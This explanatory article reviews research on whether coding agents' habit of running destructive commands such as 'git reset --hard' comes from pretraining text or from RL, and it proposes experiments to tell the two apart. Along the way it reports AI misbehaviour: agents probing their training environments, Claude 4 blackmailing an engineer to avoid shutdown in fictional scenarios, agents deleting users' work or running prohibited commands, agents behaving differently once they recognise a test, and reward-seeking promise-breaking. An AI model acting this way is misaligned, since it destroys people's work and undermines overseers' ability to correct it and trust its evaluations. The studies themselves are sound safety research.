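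The third model, Gemma-3-1B, improved even without the extra examples, from no observed successes to 48%. Qu found in the training logs that, before RL, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Similarly, if a base model produces no hard resets in a test of a few hundred prompts, that does not prove RL created the habit. RL involves far more attempts than most tests do, so behaviour that the tests miss can appear during training.

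Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found both effects in the same models. They trained small language models on records of human chess games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally with RL on puzzles with one correct solution. Because the task was chess, they could measure how the probability of each legal move changed. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model had preferred from the start.

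A probability below 5% is small but not zero, and the hard reset that a base model runs in 2 cases out of 100 would fall within that range. The chess result counts against the idea that RL only sharpens a model's most probable answers, but it doesn't show RL producing moves that had no chance of appearing before. The wrong moves also matter here, because training that raises the average score can still strengthen a bad habit in the situations the model handles worst.

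Shen and colleagues could also predict how well models would perform after RL from their penalty on held-out games at the end of pretraining. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the amount of RL, and a language model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern. The penalty does not predict which habits a model will have, however, because two base models with the same average penalty could respond very differently to the same Git error.

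All of these experiments used arithmetic, string puzzles or chess, and the largest models had fewer than 2 billion weights. The results support the general claim that RL depends heavily on what a model can already do, but they apply to a large agent's deletions only by analogy.

### Probing that grew during training

OpenAI's incident report contains evidence from a real agent. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that models sometimes went beyond their task and probed the surrounding computing environment, particularly when the tools they expected were missing or broken. Some of these attempts earned a reward, and the probing became more frequent during one training run.

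This rise is what one would expect of a reinforced habit, and it happened in an advanced model in training containers rather than in a toy experiment. However, the behavior was probing, not deleting files. The trend comes from part of a single run, and other changes during training, rather than the rewards, could have caused it. The report also does not trace the first instances to anything in the pretraining text.

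Researchers are beginning to measure such causes separately. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. It is meant to let developers change the pressure responsible instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. The remedy for a destructive habit would depend on whether deletion itself helped to pass tests or merely accompanied other actions that did.

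The variety of the tasks may be one such pressure. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about how to obtain reward competes with behaviour that earns reward without it. Even when the reward-seeking reasoning starts out very rare, it can dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough, possibly because a general approach can earn reward on every task, while a specialised one earns it on only a few. Starting again from a clean folder is a general approach. It can help with a stale build, a failed merge or a damaged installation, whereas knowing how to repair one build tool helps only in projects that use it. If the analogy holds, training on a wider range of repositories could strengthen the habit of deleting first, unless some of those repositories contain work that the agent loses points for destroying.

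## Tests that separate inherited habits from reinforced ones

When an agent deletes something its user needed, the log shows the command but not where the tendency to run it came from. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The tendency is inherited and unchanged. The base model already responded to this situation with the command about as often as the agent does.
- The tendency is inherited and amplified. The base model ran the command occasionally, and RL made it more frequent.
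- RL created the tendency. The base model practically never ran the command in this situation, and the agent came across it during training and earned rewards for it.
- The deletion was a slip. The agent had a harmless plan and got a detail wrong. For example, it meant to empty a build folder with `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, but nothing had set the variable `BUILD_DIR`, so the shell ran `rm -rf /*`.

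As of December 2026, no published study traces a coding agent's deletions to advice in its pretraining text. The four tests in the table are therefore proposals, and the evidence that they could work comes mostly from experiments on other habits.

| Explanation | Checkpoints on identical transcripts | RL in two sandboxes | Wording | Reward audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited and unchanged | Same rate in the base model and the final agent | No rise in the disposable sandbox | Forms common on the web | Attempts score the same with and without the command |
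| Inherited and amplified | Low but measurable in the base model, then rises during RL | Rises in the disposable sandbox; rises less, or falls, where work counts | Forms common on the web, perhaps narrowed to one spelling | Attempts with the command score higher |
| Created by RL | Close to zero until some point in RL | Appears in the disposable sandbox only | Paths, flags or sequences found only in training containers | Attempts with the command score higher once it appears |
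| Slip | Follows the general rate of mistakes | Little difference, unless lost points teach the agent to check | A sensible command with a wrong path or an empty variable | Attempts with the slip score the same or lower |

These predictions are for pure cases, and a real habit may have more than one cause. Even a slip can do damage because of a habit. If the agent had written `${BUILD_DIR:?}`, the shell would have stopped with an error because the variable was empty, but people seldom write the command that way. Supervised fine-tuning, which none of the four explanations covers, can also introduce a habit.

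### The same transcript at every checkpoint

For the first test, a researcher records a terminal session up to the point where the agent must choose its next command. The record might contain the user's request, `git status` output showing an unstaged edit to `report.py`, and a `git pull` that aborted because it would have overwritten that edit. The researcher then has each checkpoint continue the same record many times and counts how often the next command is `git reset --hard`.

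The transcripts have to be identical because a model's earlier actions affect the choices it faces later. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Coopshift*, a study of cooperation in seven model families. From each family, they compared checkpoints taken after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference training or RL. Copies of each checkpoint played 200-round games against one another. Showing the players the last forty rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the last stage. But a less cooperative checkpoint also produces a less cooperative history, which then influences its next move, so they gave different checkpoints the same past rounds in separate tests.

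Giving each checkpoint identical transcripts shows how it decides whether to overwrite a user's edits, but not how often it would face that decision. An agent that stashes the edits at the start of a session, for example, never faces it. To measure how often the decision arises, the researcher also has to let each checkpoint work through whole tasks.

Suppose the results for one transcript are as follows. The numbers are invented.

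| Checkpoint | Hard resets | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | −3.89 | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 5% | −2.94 | +0.95 |
| After RL | 12% | −1.99 | +0.95 |

Fine-tuning and RL each multiplied the odds of a reset by about 2.6, so they contributed equally in log-odds, the scale on which the simplified RL updates add up. In percentage points, RL seems to have contributed more than twice as much, 7 points against 3 for fine-tuning.

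With 1,000 continuations from each checkpoint, the base model would have produced only 20 resets. The 95% interval for fine-tuning's contribution would then run from about 0.4 to 1.5, and the interval for RL's from about 0.6 to 1.3. Those intervals also apply to only one transcript. The researcher needs dozens, including some that show a folder in which every edit is the agent's own. If RL made resets more common only in those folders, the agent may have learned a sensible habit, because those resets would discard only its own edits.

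Testing several checkpoints from within the RL run is more informative than testing only one from the end. A steady rise in the rate of destructive commands would fit continued reinforcement. If the rate jumped soon after the developer added a new set of tasks, those tasks would be the first to examine.

### Why the comparison does not prove a cause

The 0.95 attributed to fine-tuning is the total change over that stage. It doesn't identify the cause, because each stage changes many things at once, including the conversation format, the mix of tasks and the style of the people or models that wrote the examples. RL might also have added a different amount if it had started from a different fine-tuned model.

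Some of the change during RL may originate in the pretraining text. When Zhao and colleagues doubled one dataset in the corpus, a different style became dominant during RL, although the base model's mix of styles had hardly changed. Their larger model also shifted towards prose, even though prose was initially its least common style and was less accurate than one of the alternatives. A 2% rate in the base model therefore doesn't rule out pretraining as an important cause of the 12% rate after RL.

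To show what causes a habit, a researcher has to change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. In the two models with checkpoints from every stage, the answers changed during supervised fine-tuning, but that didn't identify which examples were responsible. Laubrock then fine-tuned models on otherwise identical data with and without 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts. The extra examples improved the answers on newspaper and textbook material and reversed them on chat messages. Because the training data differed only in those examples, the comparison supports a causal claim about them. The mixed results also suggest that using a few thousand careful transcripts to correct a Git habit might make an agent more careful in some kinds of folder and less careful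 in others.

### Prompting a base model fairly

A base model continues documents, and it has had little or no practice following a harness's instructions or issuing commands in the harness's format. It may therefore respond to an agent's prompt with another forum post, a list of questions or nonsense. The lack of a hard reset in such a response isn't evidence that the model is cautious.

In the invented example, suppose only 40% of the base model's continuations contain a valid command, and 2% of those commands are hard resets. Counting the invalid continuations as harmless would lower the base model's rate to 0.8%. Fine-tuning would then seem to have added almost 1.9 to the log-odds of a hard reset, twice the correct figure, but much of that increase would come from the model learning to issue valid commands. The researcher should report the share of valid commands separately.

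A plain terminal log is a fairer prompt, since base models were trained on many of them. It can begin with two or three short sessions that solve unrelated problems, to establish the format. Those sessions shouldn't include a destructive command or a conspicuous precaution, as the model may imitate either. Every checkpoint should be given the same log, and the trained checkpoints should also be tested on the same situation in their usual harness format. If the final agent resets in 12% of harness sessions but 4% of plain logs, part of the apparent training effect comes from the format.

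The framing also matters, because the base model is more likely to write about a disaster if the log looks like the start of a blog post about one. Testing several framings with the same folder state would show how much the 2% figure depends on the framing.

### Models with public checkpoints

Outsiders can't run this comparison on the leading commercial models, but they can on some open ones. The Allen Institute for AI has published checkpoints and data from each training stage of *Olmo 3*, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights. Between supervised fine-tuning and RL, these models go through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Comparing only the checkpoints from before DPO and after RL would therefore combine the effects of both. The institute also trained RL-Zero versions by applying RL directly to the 7-billion-weight base model,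 using tasks in mathematics, code and instruction following. Researchers can use these to study RL's effects without prior supervised fine-tuning.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is closer to a coding agent. The release includes 380 checkpoints of six models, from 0.9 to 375 billion weights, along with the pretraining data and the code for RL. The developers trained the largest model in an unusual order. They trained separate RL experts in five areas, merged their weights into one model and then applied supervised fine-tuning. A researcher who assumed the usual order would credit RL with changes that fine-tuning made. For the later training data, the developers released pipelines for regenerating it but not the data itself, so an outsider may be able to find the stage at which a habit grew but not the examples it came from.

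### One starting model, two sandboxes

The sandbox comparison directly tests whether training in disposable environments reinforces destructive habits. Two copies of the same model go through RL on the same programming tasks and earn the same reward for passing the tests. One copy works in disposable containers where the repository starts clean. The other works in folders that also hold work a person would not want to lose, such as an unstaged edit, an untracked file of results and a handwritten `.env`. After each attempt, a program compares these items with backups and gives a score of zero if the agent has destroyed any of them.

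The files need varied names and contents, or the agent might learn to protect only `notes.md`. Some tasks must also require a deletion, such as removing a stale build folder. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by never deleting anything, which would make it less useful and the comparison less informative.

A third copy should train in folders with the same files but no penalty for losing them. This would separate the effect of seeing someone else's work from the effect of being penalized for losing it. The researcher then tests all three copies on new folders.

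Suppose the starting model runs a destructive command in 5% of the test folders. After RL, the rate is 12% for the copy trained in the disposable sandbox, 11% for the copy trained with somebody's files present but no penalty, and 1% for the copy that lost points. These invented results would show that RL in disposable containers had reinforced the habit and that adding the files without a penalty had barely helped. They wouldn't show where the original 5% came from. A penalty can suppress a habit whatever its origin, so a fall to 1% is compatible with a habit inherited from the web. Comparing the starting model with the copy from the disposable sandbox is more useful for that question. If that copy stayed at 5%, RL in disposable containers would not be needed to explain the habit.

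OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. This setup resembles a sandbox where preserving existing work counts toward the reward. Adding the simulated user to production training may be a good remedy for destructive habits, but testing whether the habits were inherited or reinforced also requires a matched training run without it.

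Each version of the training needs several runs. With only one run in each sandbox, chance alone could produce the difference between 12% and 5%, as Geodesic's simulations suggest.

A test of the starting model can miss a rare inherited habit that RL later reinforces. If none of 1,000 continuations contains a hard reset, the true rate could still be about 0.3%.

### Web spellings and container paths

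The wording of a command can sometimes reveal where a model learned it. Suppose a developer's training containers always keep the project in `/work/repo`, a path that almost never appears on the web. If the agent later runs `rm -rf /work/repo/build` on a laptop with no such folder, the path probably came from training in those containers.

Zhao and colleagues tracked their models' styles by searching the output for the datasets' distinctive tags and formatting. A developer could add similar markers on purpose, for instance by giving each group of training containers its own folder name.

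The spelling of a command provides weaker evidence. Suppose 5% of the `git clean` commands in both the corpus and the base model's output use the order `-xdf`, but after RL the agent uses it 70% of the time. Later training favoured that spelling, but it may not have made the agent clean more often. RL can settle on one form for no useful reason, as it did with the quotation marks in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Researchers should therefore count separately how often the agent cleans a folder and how often it uses each spelling.

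A spelling that is common on the web is even weaker evidence of whether a habit was inherited or reinforced. An agent would use that spelling whether it had only learned the habit from web text or RL had then made the habit ten times as frequent. Only wording that is rare on the web helps much, and it can also come from fine-tuning transcripts recorded in similar containers or from the harness's instructions. The first check is to search those transcripts and instructions for `/work/repo`.

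Varying how a situation is described can provide better evidence than inspecting the command. The researcher keeps the state of the folder fixed but varies whether the request sounds like a forum question about forcing a pull and whether the folder's path suggests a training container or a person's home directory. If the forum wording raises the base model's rate of destructive commands, that part of the habit is inherited. If a container-like path raises the rate only after RL, training in containers is the more likely source.

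Suppose the base model resets in 2% of container-like folders and 2% of home folders, while the trained agent resets in 20% and 6%, respectively. The 20% rate may be harmless, because all the edits in a training container are usually the agent's own. The 6% rate is more worrying, because it suggests that a habit suited to containers has carried over to people's folders.

### A reward audit and the goblins

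A developer can audit rewards by checking whether saved RL rollouts that contain the habit scored higher than other attempts at the same task. OpenAI has published a similar investigation of a much less harmful habit.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. The company wasn't especially alarmed at first. After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, it found that the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

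The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language and an enjoyment of the world's strangeness, which could have produced some mentions of goblins without any special training. Their concentration under that personality therefore didn't show that RL was responsible. But the habit also seemed to grow from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

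OpenAI used Codex to compare RL outputs that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the audit had pooled all tasks instead of comparing outputs within each one, outputs with creatures could have seemed to earn higher scores merely because they were common in tasks where most answers scored well.

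This explained the goblins under the Nerdy personality, but they also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with the instructions. For rare words, equal proportional growth means that the log-odds rose by about the same amount in both conditions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the rewarded condition to unrewarded ones.

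Mentions of goblins then entered the supervised fine-tuning data. Developers reuse model-written rollouts as examples, so a phrase that RL makes more common can appear in the next round of fine-tuning and become more common still. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

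OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures such as goblins and gremlins, and filtered out training data containing words for them. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

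The evidence that the reward caused the increase is good but circumstantial. OpenAI reports no matched training run without the reward, and it doesn't give the number of datasets in the audit or the size of the score differences. However, the audit, the rise during training and the contents of the fine-tuning data all support that explanation. Using the word "goblin" is a reinforced habit, and probably an inherited one too, since models had used it before GPT-5.1.

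The spread beyond the Nerdy personality is the most relevant finding for coding agents. Like that personality, a disposable container is a setting where a particular reward applies. If deleting files earns a reward there, the habit could also appear on laptops, where nobody rewarded it. This is an analogy, since choosing a metaphor differs in many ways from choosing a command.

### Auditing rewards for deletion

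The same audit would work for `git clean -fdx`. For each task, the developer compares the average score of the rollouts that contain the command with the average score of those that don't. Eight rollouts of a single task provide almost no evidence, so the developer has to combine results from many tasks.

Rollouts with the command might score higher only because the command accompanies other useful actions, as in the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe. To check, the developer can restore a saved container to the moment just before the deletion and let the agent continue many times. The harness lets the command run in half of these continuations and blocks it in the other half, so that the agent has to do something else. If the agent passes the tests 60% of the time in both halves, the deletion was only accompanying success. If blocking the command lowers the pass rate to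 50%, the deletion was helping the agent earn reward.

The audit should use the full reward rather than test results alone. For example, if the developer also penalises long attempts, a quick deletion could score higher than a careful diagnosis that passes the tests just as often.

RL may have amplified a habit even if the audit finds no advantage. Training can amplify the more common of two equally good strategies when a third does worse, as in Geodesic's model. Amplified habits will therefore tend to score higher, as predicted in the table, but not always. The audit is most useful when it finds a large advantage, because the developer then knows which reward to change.

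### A habit that Anthropic traced to pretraining

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about where a habit began when it investigated blackmail by Claude. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded blackmail. The behaviour might have been a bad generalisation from Claude's other training, including training for capabilities. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that in these scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

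When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the great majority of its safety data was ordinary chat in which the model used no tools. In the blackmail scenario, the model was an agent with tools. Anthropic now thinks this gap was largely responsible for the model's behavior. It thinks the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in such a story might.

In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. This suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name was only part of the explanation.

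The researchers also found that training a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs before the usual fine-tuning reduced the misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, they applied RL to several versions of a smaller model, and misbehaviour declined even in the version without special preparation. They took this as evidence that neither the safety training nor the rest of the training had caused the problem.

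That last inference is weaker than it looks, because the RL experiment used only harmlessness tasks, which Kutasov and colleagues chose as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. A decline in misbehaviour with those tasks is little evidence of what Claude 4's other RL tasks, such as programming, might have done. The result with the stories isn't decisive either, because new text can correct a behaviour whatever caused it. The name change is good evidence of a gap in the safety training, but it doesn't show which text filled that gap.

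Anthropic was more definite in public. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post in which the company attributes the blackmail threats to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The company adds that training after pretraining "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't improving it either. By this account, the habit was inherited and later training left it unchanged. Anthropic named a broad kind of text but no particular documents, whereas OpenAI could name the reward that favoured goblins.

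A similar gap could preserve a habit of running destructive commands. Suppose a developer's safety training teaches a model to warn people about `git reset --hard` in conversation but includes few terminal sessions. The model might give good advice about the command and still run it while working as an agent. A researcher could test for this by presenting the same folder in a chat, in the agent's usual harness and in an unfamiliar harness under another name. If the model ran the command more often in settings less like its safety training, and as often as the base model in the least familiar one, that would be evidence that the habit was inherited.

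### Transcripts from other models

Supervised fine-tuning on model-written transcripts can pass on a destructive habit even when the transcripts contain no destructive commands. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher model on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right answer, such as removing a file of exploit code. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns, including "rm", "clean" and "discard". They then trained a student, a fresh copy of the model the teacher started from, on the remaining plans.

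The student then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the item or do something reversible. Its first substantive choice was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A control student, whose teacher was trained on the same tasks with reversible tools instead of destructive ones, chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials, so some of the increase had nothing to do with deletion. Fine-tuning on these short plans seems to have taught students to commit to an action immediately.

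The gap remained when the students could investigate before acting and the environment carried out their choices. The deleting teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model. Dang and colleagues also added a language model to screen the training plans for remaining hints of deletion. It removed 1 of 1,200 plans, and the transfer did not weaken.

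These students chose among tools such as `delete_file`, not Git commands. Results also varied greatly between training runs, with first-choice rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% for three students of the same kind. The effect was smaller when the student came from a different model family than the teacher, and explicit prohibitions still largely worked. Even so, this is direct evidence that an agent can acquire a habit of deleting from another model.

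If a model's hard-reset rate rises from 2% to 5% during fine-tuning, the training transcripts could be responsible even if a search finds no hard resets in them. A better check than searching the transcripts is to fine-tune several copies of the same base model on transcripts from each of two teacher models, one that deletes readily and one that doesn't, using the same tasks for both, and compare the results.

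Base models can also learn habits from model-written text. K2-Horizon's pretraining data includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and its developers begin adding agent transcripts in mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training data includes examples of instructions and reasoning. A base model that runs `git reset --hard` in 2% of cases might have learned it from an older agent whose RL had reinforced the habit. The checkpoint comparison would correctly show that the new model inherited the habit, but not whether the habit came from forum advice.

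Using a checkpoint from before mid-training reduces this problem but won't remove it if the pretraining corpus already contains agents' work. StarCoder2, an older model, can serve as a further comparison because the source code and Stack Overflow text it was trained on date from 2023, before coding agents had written much of either. If StarCoder2 continues the same terminal logs with hard resets about as often, human text is a more plausible source of the habit.

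### Instructions in the harness

The harness can change an agent's behaviour without any change to the model's weights. The instructions in OpenDev, the open-source agent that Bui describes, require confirmation before the model runs `rm -rf` or `git reset --hard`, or force-pushes. They also forbid using a destructive action as a shortcut past an obstacle. But if the user explicitly asks the agent to work more autonomously, the instructions allow it to proceed without asking. One sentence from the user could therefore change how often the agent deletes files. A researcher who compared an old model in one harness with a new model in another might mistake an effect of the harness for an effect of training.

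Models don't always obey such instructions. In the scenario by Ding and colleagues, for example, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and ChatGLM-4.6 both ran a hard reset that the instructions prohibited. Training generally makes models better at following such rules, so a prohibition can hide a growing habit. Suppose RL raises an agent's reset rate from 5% to 12% when no rule applies, but also teaches it to obey the harness more reliably. With the rule in place, its rate might fall from 4% to 1%. The agent would then look safer after RL in a test that always included the rule, and the stronger habit would appear only when somebody used the model in a harness without that rule.

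The solution is to run every checkpoint in the same harness, once with the rule and once without. The rate without the rule is the better measure of the habit, though what users of that harness experience will be closer to the rate with it.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test. A file named `precious_data_do_not_delete.txt` makes the test obvious, and subtler signs may be enough. This problem particularly affects comparisons between checkpoints, because the ability to recognise tests changes during training.

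Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured whether the Olmo 3 models distinguish tests from ordinary use. They used a probe, a simple classifier that separates evaluation questions from ordinary users' messages based on a model's internal activations. The probe already worked to some extent on the base models, improved after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. The models seldom mentioned being in a test. In the smaller model, the share of responses with at least a weak sign of such awareness rose from 0.5% before fine-tuning to 3.7% after it. The probe's results barely predicted which responses would contain such a sign, so an agent's failure to mention a test doesn't show that it mistook the test for real work.

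If the reset rate fell between the base model and the fine-tuned one, the model might have become more careful or better at noticing tests. Heidari and colleagues did not study Git or other terminal work, so they can't say how large this effect would be.

A model's beliefs about what a test rewards can matter as much as whether it recognises the test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints from a run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking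 a promise.

The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap between the two copies of the checkpoint grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. Over the course of RL, the model's behaviour came to depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewards.

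The same method could show whether a destructive command is a habit. One copy of an agent would learn from documents that graders check whether a user's uncommitted files survive, and the other copy would learn that graders check only the project's tests. If both copies ran `git reset --hard` equally often, the tendency wouldn't depend on beliefs about grading. If the first copy almost stopped while the second kept running it, the agent would be adjusting its behavior to what it expected graders to reward. A low rate in an obvious test would then be poor evidence of how the agent treats files when it thinks nobody is checking.

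Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model's weights because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated the contrast between the grader and the user as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

Researchers can make a test harder to recognise by copying real project folders, with the owners' permission, and keeping the valuable files' ordinary names. They can then compare how often the same agent deletes uncommitted work in the test and in everyday use. If it does so in 1% of test folders but 6% of comparable real ones, the test is measuring something other than the habit.

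## Changing the pretraining text as a test and as a remedy

The most direct way to test whether forum advice gives agents a destructive habit is to change the advice and train the model again. If two models differ only in the Git advice in their pretraining text, and one consistently deletes files more often, the advice caused the difference. Comparing checkpoints, sandboxes or rewards can't show what would have happened without the advice, because the pretraining text stays the same.

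Retraining also captures effects that other methods miss. Training a model without a thousand similar pages measures their combined effect, which influence functions can overlook. Retraining would also reveal advice that barely changes the base model but affects which habit RL later strengthens. This may have happened when Zhao and colleagues doubled one dataset.

### Three versions of one corpus

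A researcher could train three small models from scratch on corpora that differ only in the passages recommending destructive commands. The first corpus keeps these passages. The second replaces them with other programming text, so that every model trains on the same number of tokens. The third keeps the commands but states their assumptions and shows how to check them.

The one-line post by christopher-paul-shaw fetches from the server, resets hard and cleans. The version in the third corpus would add an explanation that these commands discard uncommitted edits and untracked files, and drop unpushed commits from the branch, followed by two terminal sessions. In one, `git status` lists no changes, `git log origin/master..HEAD` lists no unpushed commits, and the developer runs the reset. In the other, `git status` lists an edited file, and the developer runs `git stash --include-untracked`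 first. A model could learn from these sessions that the decision depends on the state of the folder.

Removal has to be narrow, because deleting every document that contains `git reset --hard` would also delete manual pages, warnings and accounts of lost work, and the researcher couldn't tell which of these deletions had changed the model. A test of rewriting needs a control, because the new passages are longer and tidier than the originals and a model probably wrote them. The control could be a fourth corpus with the same passages in the same new style, but without the checks.

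All the models then go through the same supervised fine-tuning and the same RL in disposable containers. Before and after RL, the researcher gives them identical transcripts and counts the destructive commands they issue in folders that hold someone's unsaved work. The experiment takes a lot of compute because each corpus needs several training runs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. At that size, three corpora with three runs each would take about 180,000 GPU-hours before any RL.

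### What each result would mean

The table shows five possible outcomes, with invented rates of destructive commands before and after RL.

| Advice intact | Advice removed | Advice rewritten | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% → 12% | 0.2% → 1.3% | 0.5% → 3.2% | The advice supplied much of the habit, and RL amplified it |
| 2% → 12% | 0.2% → 12% | 0.5% → 12% | The advice shaped the base model, but RL determined the final rate |
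| 2% → 12% | 2% → 3% | 2% → 3% | The advice affected which habit RL strengthened |
| 2% → 12% | 2% → 12% | 2% → 12% | The recommendations made no difference |
| 2% → 12% | 3% → 17% | 0.5% → 3.2% | The removed passages had also taught caution |

In the first row, RL adds about 1.9 to the log-odds in all three models, so the gap between them remains. In the second row, the gap closes, so changing the text would not be a remedy unless the developer also changed the RL. The fourth row is the hardest to interpret, because the habit might come from later training, the removal might have missed many recommendations, or the model might have learned the same response from scripts and manuals.

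Experiments on small models could show that advice in the pretraining text can cause the habit, but not how much of a large agent's habit comes from it. Tice and colleagues note that their models can't handle the long contexts and tools that realistic agent tests require. A larger model might also infer a command's danger from manuals and incident reports, even if no recommendation mentions it.

A null result is even weaker evidence, because it may reflect the size of the model tested. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that adding up to 50 million tokens of documents had no effect on the behaviour of a model with 4 billion weights, although similar documents changed the behaviour of larger models.

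### Filtering can backfire

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared removing text with rewriting it for a different problem, harmful answers to users. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on a mixture that included educational web pages and Stack Overflow. They scored text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very unsafe) and changed the corpus in stages. After pretraining, every model went through instruction tuning with examples of refusals, then fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which can weaken earlier safety training. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

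| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text scoring 1–3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text scoring 4–5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Removal alone made the models less safe. Maini and colleagues think this happened because a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each change was added to the earlier ones, so the table doesn't show the effect of the explanatory articles on their own. The team also marked unsafe passages with a special tag during pretraining, which makes it possible to steer the model's output away from such text. Tagging brought the rate down to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the team introduced the tag only during instruction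 tuning.

Immediately after pretraining, harmful requests succeeded 44% of the time with the standard model and 11% with the model pretrained for safety. After instruction tuning, all the models refused almost every harmful request, so the difference nearly disappeared, but it reappeared after the mathematics fine-tuning. A Git experiment could likewise miss a real difference if the researcher tested the models only after safety training. But Maini and colleagues didn't use RL, so their results don't show whether the benefit would remain after RL.

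Filtering worked much better for O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered the pretraining text of a model with 6.9 billion weights to limit its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The resulting model did poorly on questions about the subject and resisted acquiring the knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Its general abilities did not clearly decline.

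O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, than for general tendencies such as toxicity. Both sets of results are consistent with this. Running `git reset --hard` without checking is a tendency. The knowledge it requires is one short command, which the agent can find in Git's built-in help.

Their filtered models also used dangerous information well when it appeared in the prompt. A project's README may likewise supply advice that was missing from the training text. If it recommends `git clean -fdx` for a broken build, an agent trained on text that never discussed the command could still copy it without knowing what it deletes.

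### Whether added text survives later training

A developer can also add examples of the desired behaviour instead of removing text. Tice and colleagues did this to study a broader question, whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it takes the role of one. They pretrained four models and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown.

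The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AIs that behaved well, equal to about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. The added text also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no matching documents.

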